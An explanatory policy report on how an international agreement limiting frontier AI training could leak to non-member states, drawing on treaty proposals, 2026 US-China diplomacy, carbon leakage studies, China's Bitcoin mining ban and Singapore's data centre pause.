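# Leakage of frontier AI development to states outside an agreement

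## What leakage is and what an AI agreement would restrict

Leakage occurs when restricting an activity in the states inside an agreement causes that activity to appear or grow in states outside it. The term comes from climate policy. If one country charges its steelmakers for carbon dioxide and its neighbour does not, some steelmaking may shift to the neighbour, where the added emissions would offset part of the first country's cut.

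The same could happen with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until it performs well. Some researchers and politicians want states to limit this training because they fear that people will misuse the strongest systems or that nobody will be able to control them. An agreement to do so would probably bind only some states at first. This report calls those states member states and the rest non-member states.

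The leakage rate puts a number on the problem:

leakage rate = increase in non-member states ÷ reduction in member states

The reduction in training in member states and the increase elsewhere are both measured against what would have happened without the agreement, not against the previous year. In a hypothetical example, companies in member states would have carried out ten training runs next year, each using 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the agreement stops all ten. The reduction is 10^28 operations. Developers in non-member states would have used 10^27 operations without the agreement, but they gain some of the chips, money and customers that would have gone to companies in member states, and use 3 × 10^27 instead. The increase is 2 × 10^27 operations and the leakage rate is 20%, so the worldwide reduction is 80% of the reduction in member states. At a leakage rate of 100%, training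 would move to non-member states and the worldwide total would not fall. Above 100%, there would be more training worldwide than without the agreement.

The 10^27 operations that non-member states would have used anyway are free-riding. Those states benefit from whatever safety the members' restraint brings without restraining themselves, but the agreement did not cause their activity, so it is not counted in the numerator. Because AI development is growing in many countries, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count all of that growth as leakage.

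Leakage also differs from secret cheating. A member state that trains a forbidden model in a hidden facility has broken the agreement, and the remedy is better inspection. Leakage can consist entirely of legal acts, so inspectors could search every data centre in the member states and find no violation.

Free-riding can defeat an agreement even without leakage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It also estimates that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. These are rough judgements. That developer could catch up without any chips or researchers crossing a border, but leakage would let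 it do so sooner.

### Why AI has no equivalent of the tonne

AI development has no unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Economists can therefore add up tonnes and compare them across borders.

The obvious way to measure leakage is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the example, developers in non-member states could spend the extra 2 × 10^27 FLOP on two runs as large as the cancelled ones or on a hundred runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, and the leakage rate would be 20% either way. Another measure is the number of frontier training runs, meaning runs that produce a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. By that measure, the two large runs still give 20%, since ten were cancelled, but the hundred small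 ones give zero. If leakage is measured by the highest capability reached anywhere, the two large runs put the rate far above 20%. If the ten cancelled models would all have been about equally good, a single replacement would make the world's best model roughly as capable as it would have been without any agreement.

Advocates of an agreement care about capability, but it is the hardest of these to count. Capabilities cannot be added together, because two equal models do not amount to one model with twice the ability. The tests are also weak. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, notes that small changes to the wording of a test question can change a model's score significantly. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, has warned that they cannot certify a system as safe. Counting frontier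 runs avoids some of these problems, but there are so few runs that one more or less changes the rate in the example by ten points, and somebody still has to decide which runs count as frontier.

Training compute has a practical advantage because it depends on physical chips, which a handful of companies make and governments can trace. Its drawback is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year, so a leak of the same amount of compute becomes more serious over time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would have regulators revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the later refinement of the model and the computing it does when people use it.

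Most treaty proposals still settle for restricting training compute, so a leakage rate measured in FLOP is the one that could be estimated. A rate of 20% would not necessarily mean that a fifth of the danger had leaked.

### How to calculate training compute

The calculation needs four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed developers get in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Analysts often convert AI chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. The H100, which the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usually used in training.

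Take 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

For comparison, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would have needed about nineteen months to train it.

The thresholds in existing proposals differ widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10^21 FLOP, which the 1,000 chips would pass in 42 minutes. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25, which would take the same cluster nearly ten months. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but it places extra duties on the developers of larger models and does not forbid them.

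The threshold determines who outside the agreement could do the restricted work. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 1,000 of them cost about $31 million, which a mid-sized company could afford. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same 30 days takes 100,000 chips and about $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. A lower threshold therefore restricts more dangerous work inside the agreement, but many more actors outside it could afford to take up that work.

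### Two proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is among the strictest such proposals. MIRI, a US research organisation, thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. The draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other states.

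The draft agreement sets three tiers of rules for training. Developers could train models freely below 10^22 FLOP, would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could not train models above 10^24 FLOP at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would ban training at a scale that companies had already used for publicly released models. They justify this limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms will make a future 10^24 FLOP model stronger than one trained today.

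To enforce the tiers, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. By the training formula, 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but not the outright ban, unless they pooled it with many others.

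The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise allow developers to build more capable AI while staying under the ceiling. For states that stay outside the agreement, it provides for export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects. The proposal expects a coalition that includes both powers to attract nearly every other state, but concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

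Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, based his proposal on controlling chips rather than on a ban. He modelled it on the nuclear order, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have nuclear weapons. States would regulate frontier training at home, requiring notification, risk assessments and safety tests for the largest runs. An International AI Agency would check that each state's rules met a common standard, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without certified rules from importing advanced AI chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, and later add custody records, random audits and on-chip security features.

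The two designs would affect leakage quite differently. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wants to build a larger model can do so only outside the coalition, which is a strong reason to leave. Under Belfield's, frontier training stays legal in certified states, so a developer that leaves gains only freedom from supervision, in a place that cannot import the chips. His scheme depends on controlling the chip supply. He is optimistic about that because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export-control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But he adds that the case would be weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, advanced. A chipmaker outside the scheme would also weaken it.

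### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No state has accepted a binding limit on frontier training, and the two governments whose consent matters most are discussing much smaller measures. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

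Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. There was no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Before their talks, Trump told the leaders there that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported the remark alongside a warning from the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, that the lack of global governance is an "enormous risk". Trump's position may be less fixed than his remark suggests, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action,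 Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations.

The meeting produced little in writing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the incident channel remained an agreement in principle with unclear scope. Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

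The US government has asked more of American companies than of other states. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In early December, the White House set deadlines for them to hire outside auditors and adopt internal controls. None of the commitments reported in Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* caps training.

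No agreement restricts frontier AI development yet, so any estimate of the leakage rate has to be based on the supply of chips, the behaviour of companies and the record of other agreements.

### The channels

Restricted work could reach non-member states in several ways:

- New data centres. Chips that developers in member states stop buying go to data centres in non-member states. Customers may follow, and their payments would finance more chips.
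- Remote access. A developer stays in a member state and uses chips in someone else's data centre in a non-member state, usually by renting them, without receiving any hardware.
- Relocation. A company moves its headquarters and staff, or researchers leave one by one for employers in non-member states.
- Subsidiaries and capital. A company stays where it is and has a foreign subsidiary do the training, much as a shipowner registers a vessel under a flag of convenience, in a state with laxer rules and little connection to the owner. Investors can get the same result by funding a foreign developer.
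- Suppliers outside the controls. If member states refuse to sell chips, buyers turn to chipmakers that the agreement does not reach, and the extra orders help those chipmakers grow.
- Spread without relocation. Researchers publish a method, a company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or a thief copies the parameters of a closed one. Developers in non-member states then build on it. Strictly, this counts as leakage only where the members' restrictions prompted the extra work; otherwise it is free-riding from a better starting point.

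## What studies of carbon leakage have found

The best measurements of leakage come from climate policy, where some governments have charged for carbon dioxide emissions since the 2000s while many of their trading partners have not. Most of this research concerns emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total emissions and issues permits up to the cap. Companies trade the permits, which puts a price on each tonne emitted. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts 38 such systems in operation in 2025, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

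### How a carbon price raises emissions abroad

When a carbon price raises the cost of steel, customers may switch to foreign mills, and a steelmaker may build its next mill abroad even if it keeps its existing one running. Economists call both effects the competitiveness channel and expect sales to shift before investment does.

Emissions can rise abroad even if no manufacturer loses business to foreign competitors. When a large group of countries burns less coal, oil and gas, the world prices of these fuels fall, and buyers elsewhere burn more. If fuel producers extract as much as before, those buyers burn everything the group saved, but if producers cut production, most of the saving lasts.

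Leakage can also be negative, meaning that emissions fall abroad too. A carbon price gives companies a reason to develop cleaner processes, which companies in other countries may then adopt. Sadayuki and Arimura, whose work Chen and colleagues review, found a similar effect within companies. Those covered by the emissions trading systems in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well as their regulated ones.

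### What the models predict

Most estimates of leakage rates come from simulating an economy with and without the policy. Chen and colleagues searched two databases of academic papers in May 2024 and kept 64 studies, after discarding observational studies with a medium or high risk of bias. Twenty-five of the modelling studies gave leakage rates that could be included in one comparison, and these ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Chen and colleagues treat that mean as illustrative only, because the models cover different countries and policies.

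Two features of the policies explain some of the spread in estimates. Across 217 estimates, the leakage rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that the policy covers. It is also about 9 points lower when the policy includes a measure against leakage, such as a border adjustment or a subsidy per unit of output. A border adjustment charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. An output subsidy discourages companies from cutting production at home, though the effect of subsidies on their own was not statistically significant.

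An earlier review, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013), used 310 estimates from 25 studies. It found mean leakage of 14% without a border adjustment and 6% with one. With everything else held constant, the two reviews found that a border adjustment reduces leakage by similar amounts, 6 percentage points in the older review and 8 in the newer.

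The two reviews disagree on much else. Chen and colleagues find that leakage is 17 percentage points lower in models of the whole economy than in other models, whereas Branger and Quirion find it 6 points higher. Both results are plausible. Models of the whole economy include falling fuel prices, which should raise their estimates, but many of the narrower models in Chen and colleagues' review cover energy or carbon-intensive industries, where leakage is probably high.

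The reviews also differ on how much wider coverage reduces leakage. Branger and Quirion estimate that expanding coverage from Europe alone (15% of world emissions) to most industrialised countries plus China (71%) would lower the leakage rate by 7 percentage points. The coefficient in Chen and colleagues' analysis implies a drop of about 27 points.

Even the effect of a stricter target is unclear. In one model that Branger and Quirion cite, leakage falls from 32% to 27% as Europe's emissions cut rises from 10% to 30%. In another, leakage rises from 15% to 21%. The models give good reason to expect some leakage, and less with a larger coalition, but little reason to prefer a leakage estimate of 10% to one of 30%.

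### What companies have done

Researchers have also looked for leakage in records of trade, emissions and investment. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of trade in goods and found an average effect of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09, which is not significant evidence that emissions trading shifted trade. Four studies of whether companies shifted emissions to their own subsidiaries outside the regulated area also show no significant effect overall, although companies under China's regional pilot systems did shift some emissions.

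Pooled results from four studies show that companies moved investment outside the regulated area, with an effect of 1.07 and an interval from 0.54 to 1.59. This is not a leakage rate, because the studies measured the number and value of investments, not how many tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions moved with them. One study of the EU system found that the overall effect was small.

Still, companies reacted to weak incentives. Researchers found a shift in investment three years after China's pilot systems began, at an average carbon price of about $5 a tonne. Among Italian and German companies, the shift was larger in industries that need less fixed capital and can move more easily.

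Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, tried to get an actual leakage rate out of observed data. Carbon prices had varied too little to be of much use, so they used energy prices, which taxes affect in a similar way. In data on 38 countries from 2005 to 2015, a 1% rise in an industry's energy price lowered its emissions by 0.52% and the carbon embodied in its exports by 0.32%. The carbon embodied in imports rose by 0.016%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If foreign consumption stays the same, foreign producers make up for every tonne of lost exports or extra imports, so:

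leakage rate = (0.32 × carbon in exports + 0.016 × carbon in imports) ÷ (0.52 × domestic emissions)

The formula gives a leakage rate of about 7% for the United States, which has 259 million tonnes in exports, 999 million in imports and 2,767 million in domestic emissions. The average across countries is 25%. Small economies that trade heavily have higher rates, such as 35% for Belgium. The rate for 14 EU countries and the UK, taken as one bloc, is 15%. Since the formula uses the same three elasticities for every country, these differences come entirely from how much each country trades relative to its emissions. The method leaves out falling fuel prices, so it probably understates leakage from large economies.

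A toolkit from the think tank IISD (2024) gives two estimates from historical data. In one, emissions abroad rise by 25 tonnes for every 100 tonnes cut at home, and in the other they rise by 13 tonnes. The toolkit also warns that leakage may grow as some countries tighten their climate policies faster than others.

Other data suggest that leakage could even be negative. Across 111 countries from 1996 to 2018, climate laws had no significant net effect on the carbon embodied in trade. When a country's largest export partner passed a climate law, the country's emissions per dollar of output fell by about 0.9% in the long run. But these estimates are based on counts of laws, so a minor subsidy is treated the same as a national carbon price.

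### Why trade moved less than the models predicted

The near-zero result for goods comes largely from industries that paid little of the carbon price. The EU gave generous free permits to the industries most exposed to foreign competition during most of the period studied. It still gives them to many: the European Commission's list of sectors at risk of leakage for 2021–30 covers about 94% of the industrial emissions in the EU's emissions trading system. Other reasons for the result are that energy is a fairly small share of most companies' costs and that some companies could pass the carbon price on to customers. Recessions and changes in demand also affected trade more than the carbon price did.

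Another reason is that a company that has already paid for a steelworks will usually run it as long as sales cover the running costs. Trade may therefore hardly change for years, even if the company builds its next steelworks abroad. Many models leave out that investment decision because they are built on the assumption that capital cannot cross borders. They may overstate companies' lost sales and understate how much investment moves. Trade statistics can also fail to show the decision, since they add up whole industries.

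### Electricity

Leakage seems to be much higher for electricity than for goods. Power plants in neighbouring US states feed the same grid, so a retailer can replace local electricity almost immediately with imports from existing plants.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps power plant emissions in a group of north-eastern US states. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal plants inside the group generated less electricity and gas plants in surrounding states generated more. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) reports that this finding implies a leakage rate of about 50%, and that another study of the same scheme put the rate between 43% and 85%. Fell and Maniloff estimated that total emissions still dropped, because gas plants emit less carbon dioxide than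 coal plants for the same electricity.

California tried to prevent leakage of this kind. It imports about a third of its electricity, so its trading system makes importers hold permits for the emissions from the power they bring in. Sellers can avoid this requirement by swapping contracts. Suppose a dam in Oregon supplies local customers and a coal plant in Utah supplies California. If the two exchange customers, California's recorded emissions fall even though both plants run as before. In *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) used a model to estimate that leakage would be 45% without rules on imported electricity, but 9% if the state included imports in the system and prevented such swaps.

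Lo Prete and colleagues measured leakage as the share of the reduction in regulated emissions, including those from imports, that was not matched by a reduction across the whole western grid. This measure counts paper swaps as leakage. When they modelled the rules as California actually applied them, they got 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016. Their estimates from plant records are far less precise, at 41% to 218% for 2013 and 17% to 177% for 2016. These ranges are also biased towards finding leakage, because they include only the seasons and times of day when output fell in California and rose in at least one neighbouring region. The evidence for very high leakage in California therefore comes mainly from the model.

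Leakage depends on the rules of the market as well as on how easily the product is traded. In China, regulated monopolies transmit and distribute electricity, and Chen and colleagues think this makes leakage through the power trade less likely there.

### Which countries join, and what a border charge can do

How much a larger coalition reduces leakage depends on which countries join. In *Assessment of carbon leakage through the industry channel*, Paroussos, Fragkos and colleagues (2015) used a model of the world economy to estimate leakage between 2015 and 2050. They estimated a rate of 28% if the EU acted alone, 25% if the United States joined, and 3% if China joined instead. They attribute the difference to the size of China's market and to how much energy its industry uses. If China stayed out, much of the production that left Europe would go there and would emit more. These estimates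 come from a single model, and they rise if buyers switch more readily between domestic and foreign goods.

Boeters and Bollen, whom Chen and colleagues cite, conclude that a coalition needs to include fuel exporters to reduce the leakage that occurs through fuel prices. A coalition made up only of fuel buyers lowers the price for countries outside it.

Border adjustments do not solve that problem, because they apply to goods entering the coalition and not to the fuel that other countries burn for themselves. The EU is phasing one in from 2026 to replace free permits. The research network EconPol (2025) finds that it reduces leakage without eliminating it, while Ambec et al. (2024) predict that leakage in cement and steel would reverse. The results may differ partly because Ambec et al. look at two industries instead of the whole economy. Branger and Quirion found that models of single sectors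 often show no leakage once there is a border adjustment, and most such models leave out fuel prices.

### How far this applies to AI

None of these percentages is a forecast for AI, but some of the mechanisms would probably work in the same way.

The clearest evidence of leakage by companies comes from investment, and AI depends heavily on new investment. A steelworks can run for decades, whereas AI developers replace their chips far more often and keep adding capacity. Many of the chips that will train models in five years will go into data centres that have not been built yet. Existing facilities would therefore do less to keep AI development in place than they have done for steel. However, investment moved most in industries with little fixed capital, and a large data centre can cost billions of dollars. That should slow companies that want to build abroad, but not companies that can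 rent there.

AI is also more like electricity than cement, because buyers can use it far from where it is produced. It may be even easier to trade than electricity, since power lines limit how much electricity California can import, while a developer can copy a trained model to another country or serve customers there over the internet.

An AI agreement could include something like a border adjustment by barring models that break its limits from members' markets. Developers in non-member states would then have fewer customers for such models. But they could respond much as electricity sellers did in California, by selling a compliant model in member states and a more capable one everywhere else. The restricted training would then continue, even though the imported models complied.

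An average leakage rate is less useful for AI than for carbon because there are so few frontier developers. Carbon estimates pool the decisions of many companies, so one unusual decision makes little difference. In AI, a single developer's move abroad could change the leakage rate considerably.

In other respects AI would be a harder case than carbon. The reassuring results for trade in goods come from protected industries, and no proposal described so far would give AI developers an equivalent of free permits, so those results are weak evidence about AI. A steelmaker facing a carbon price can pay for its emissions and stay where it is, but a developer facing a ban has to give up the project or move it. Misch and Wingender warn that large price rises may cause different reactions from the small ones in their data, and a ban is even further from anything these studies covered. Belfield's scheme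 would be closer to carbon pricing, since it would allow frontier training under supervision.

Leakage could be easier to control in AI than in climate policy because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Many countries sell coal, oil and gas, so a climate coalition can rarely bring in enough of the producers. If the states that control the chipmakers joined an AI agreement, they could stop the chips that members no longer bought from going to non-members. If those states stayed out, the chipmakers would have a strong incentive to cut their prices and sell the chips to non-members, as fuel producers do when a coalition buys less fuel.

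## How fast computing has moved after national bans

Carbon prices gradually make it more attractive to build abroad, whereas an AI agreement could close data centres within weeks. Governments have rarely closed computing facilities that quickly, but China came close when it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, as did Singapore when it stopped approving new data centres in 2019.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

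Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world compete to confirm each batch of payments by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. This is called mining, and most miners use machines whose chips can do nothing else. Analysts measure the hashrate, or number of guesses per second, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is 10^18 guesses.

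China's cabinet announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and local authorities enforced it over the following months. Michel Rauchs, who led digital assets research at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports in *Geographic shift* (2021) that the world's hashrate fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share before the crackdown. It reached its low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. The recovery took just under six months from the low, or about seven from the start of the crackdown.

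One reason for the recovery is specific to Bitcoin. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners as a group receive about the same number of bitcoins however many machines are running. When Chinese miners went offline, every other machine earned more, which gave miners elsewhere a reason to add machines. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) concludes that the hashrate should eventually return to its old level, a leakage rate of 100%, unless a ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin. AI has no such guarantee, since nobody pays a fixed sum to whichever developers are still training. Customers might switch to developers in non-member states or make do with weaker models.

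The Cambridge data show large changes in where mining took place:

| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. It was 75.5% in September 2019, according to Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*.

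*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of mining machines crossing from China into Kazakhstan, while other machines went to Texas, Canada and South America. Inquirer's *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites* reports that larger Chinese miners moved abroad despite serious logistical problems, and that manufacturers turned to customers in North America and Central Asia to sell new machines. This shift in sales matters for AI because chipmakers can redirect new chips without anyone having to dismantle an existing data centre.

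Kazakhstan lost some of the mining it had attracted. Mining there peaked in October 2021, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners.

### How reliable the location data are

Miners usually join pools, which combine their computing power (hashrate) and share the winnings. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance ask several pools where their members' internet addresses are, then assume that the rest of the world's miners are distributed the same way. The Centre's *Methodology* says that the sampled pools accounted for only 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and that pools once headquartered in China dominated the sample. Miners can also hide their location by routing traffic through another country. Germany and Ireland together had about 9% of reported mining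 in August 2021, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either.

The ban made data on miners' locations less reliable. Reported mining in China was zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Miners could hardly have built that many hidden sites in a month. The researchers think many had probably never stopped, but had routed their traffic through foreign servers until they felt confident enough to use local ones. The total hashrate is more reliable, because analysts can infer it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Its fall in June leaves little doubt that a large part of Chinese mining did stop.

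This uncertainty greatly affects the leakage rate. In May 2021 miners in China produced 70.9 EH/s, 44% of the total, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) on DSHR's Blog, so miners elsewhere produced about 90.2 EH/s. By August, reported mining outside China had risen to about 120.7 EH/s. Dividing the increase of 30.5 EH/s by the reduction of 70.9 EH/s gives a leakage rate of 43% after three months. But if the 30 EH/s that appeared in September had been running in China all along, mining elsewhere had barely grown by August and the leakage rate was close to zero.

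By January 2022 the same calculation gives more than 180%, which is implausibly high because it attributes all growth outside China to the ban. American mining was already growing by about 2 EH/s a month in the first half of 2021, but it grew by about 8 EH/s a month between June and August, so the ban probably sped it up.

Mining never disappeared from China. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's share of global hashrate at 12.2% in mid-2026, the third largest in the world. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners. Hidden mining in China is cheating rather than leakage in the terms used here, but it suggests that even a government with extensive powers can struggle to find small computing sites.

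### Why miners could move quickly

Many Chinese miners already had practice moving their machines. Each year they trucked them from Xinjiang, where the machines ran mostly on coal power, to Sichuan for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season. During the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, according to Rauchs. A mining machine needs electricity, ventilation and an ordinary internet connection, and it can start earning as soon as someone plugs it in.

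The type of chip may also matter. Miners of Ethereum, another digital currency, mostly used graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many kinds of work and belong to the same family as most AI chips. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two networks. After the ban, Bitcoin's hashrate fell by 51% from peak to trough and Ethereum's by 26%. Bitcoin mining also became concentrated among fewer large miners for more than six months, while the concentration of Ethereum mining changed little. The study attributes the difference to GPUs being easier to resell, reuse or replace with rented ones.

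This is weak evidence that AI chips would move faster. Ethereum also had a much smaller share of its mining in China, so the network more exposed to the ban was also the one with specialised chips. The study includes a control for exposure, but a regression on only two networks cannot separate the two explanations. The study also measures how evenly miners shared the work, not how long they took to move.

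### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore's restriction was milder. From 2019 it stopped approving new data centres because they use so much land, water and electricity, but it let existing ones keep running. According to BeBeez, the government published no formal rule at the time, and companies worked out the policy when they could no longer get permits. Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity* reports that the government lifted the pause in 2022 and announced at least 300 megawatts (MW) of further capacity in May 2024.

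Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore. W.Media's *Johor* claims that capacity there rose from 10 MW to 1,500 MW in three years, but this exaggerates the growth because the larger figure includes buildings that did not yet exist. DC Byte (2024), a market research company, also gives a total above 1,500 MW for February 2024, but it counts projects under construction, committed or at an early stage as well as working data centres. BeBeez reports that Johor added 90 MW of working capacity and 1,600 MW of committed and early-stage projects in one six-month period.

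Published accounts list several causes of this growth but do not measure them. Bernama's *Moody's Ratings* (2024) reports that the credit rating agency sees Singapore's pause as directly benefiting Malaysia. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) says the pause first drew attention to Johor, but attributes the growth mainly to the state's closeness to Singapore, plentiful land and cheaper power. Demand was also rising across the region. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have invested $23.3 billion in Malaysia, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*.

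Singapore's earlier growth gives a rough idea of how much the pause contributed. Companies added about 150 MW a year there between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that pace, a three-year pause blocked about 450 MW, which is 30% of Johor's 1,500 MW. Counting Singapore's tight limits until early 2024 raises the share to nearly half. Some of the blocked demand went elsewhere, including to the Indonesian island of Batam, but demand in Singapore might also have grown faster than before. It seems plausible that the pause accounts for between a quarter and a half of Johor's 1,500 MW, and land, power and general demand for the rest.

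Computing capacity in Johor also grew much more slowly than Bitcoin mining relocated. Most of the growth came at least a year after the pause began, and much of the capacity was still only planned in 2024. This resembles the finding from carbon markets that companies redirect new investment more readily than they move existing plants. A new data centre also needs chips, and shipping advanced ones to Malaysia now requires a US export licence.

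### How long it would take to move 100,000 AI chips

An AI cluster is easier to transport than China's mining machines were. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips and weighs about 170 kg when packed, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 2,100 tonnes. A large cargo plane can carry around 100 tonnes, so about 21 flights could move the servers, and a few more could move the network equipment. Matching China's hashrate in May 2021 would have taken about 700,000 of that year's leading mining machines, with a total weight of some 10,000 tonnes.

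The difficult part is finding a site with enough power for the cluster. Each server draws up to 10 kW, so the whole cluster needs around 150 MW, including cooling and networking. Chinese miners needed far more power in total, but they could divide their machines among hundreds of sites with spare electricity. According to Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, the US mining company Marathon runs sites of about 10 MW in containers. At 1.5 kW per chip, such a site could power fewer than 7,000 H100s.

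An AI data centre also costs much more to build than a mining site. Frances cites estimates of $0.7–1 million per megawatt for mining and $8–15 million for AI, so a 150 MW site would cost at most $150 million for mining and $1.2–2.3 billion for AI. Part of the difference comes from cooling. H100 servers can be air-cooled, but Nvidia's newer racks hold 72 chips, weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling, so the building must have suitable pipes and floors.

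Technicians also have to connect the chips. A mining machine works independently, but chips in a training run constantly exchange results over high-speed links. The new site needs thousands of switches and cables, and engineers must find the faulty ones before a large run can work properly. A developer could start with part of the cluster, but training would be slower.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives an idea of the fastest possible pace. It says it set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It had an empty factory to put them in and used gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection. A new site with neither a building nor power usually takes two years or more.

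These figures suggest three rough timetables for a move:

- Two to four months if a suitable data centre is standing empty. Shipping takes a few weeks, and most of the remaining time goes on installation and testing.
- Four to eight months if there is a building and enough power, but cooling and electrical equipment still have to go in.
- Two to three years if the developer has to build the site and obtain a new power connection.

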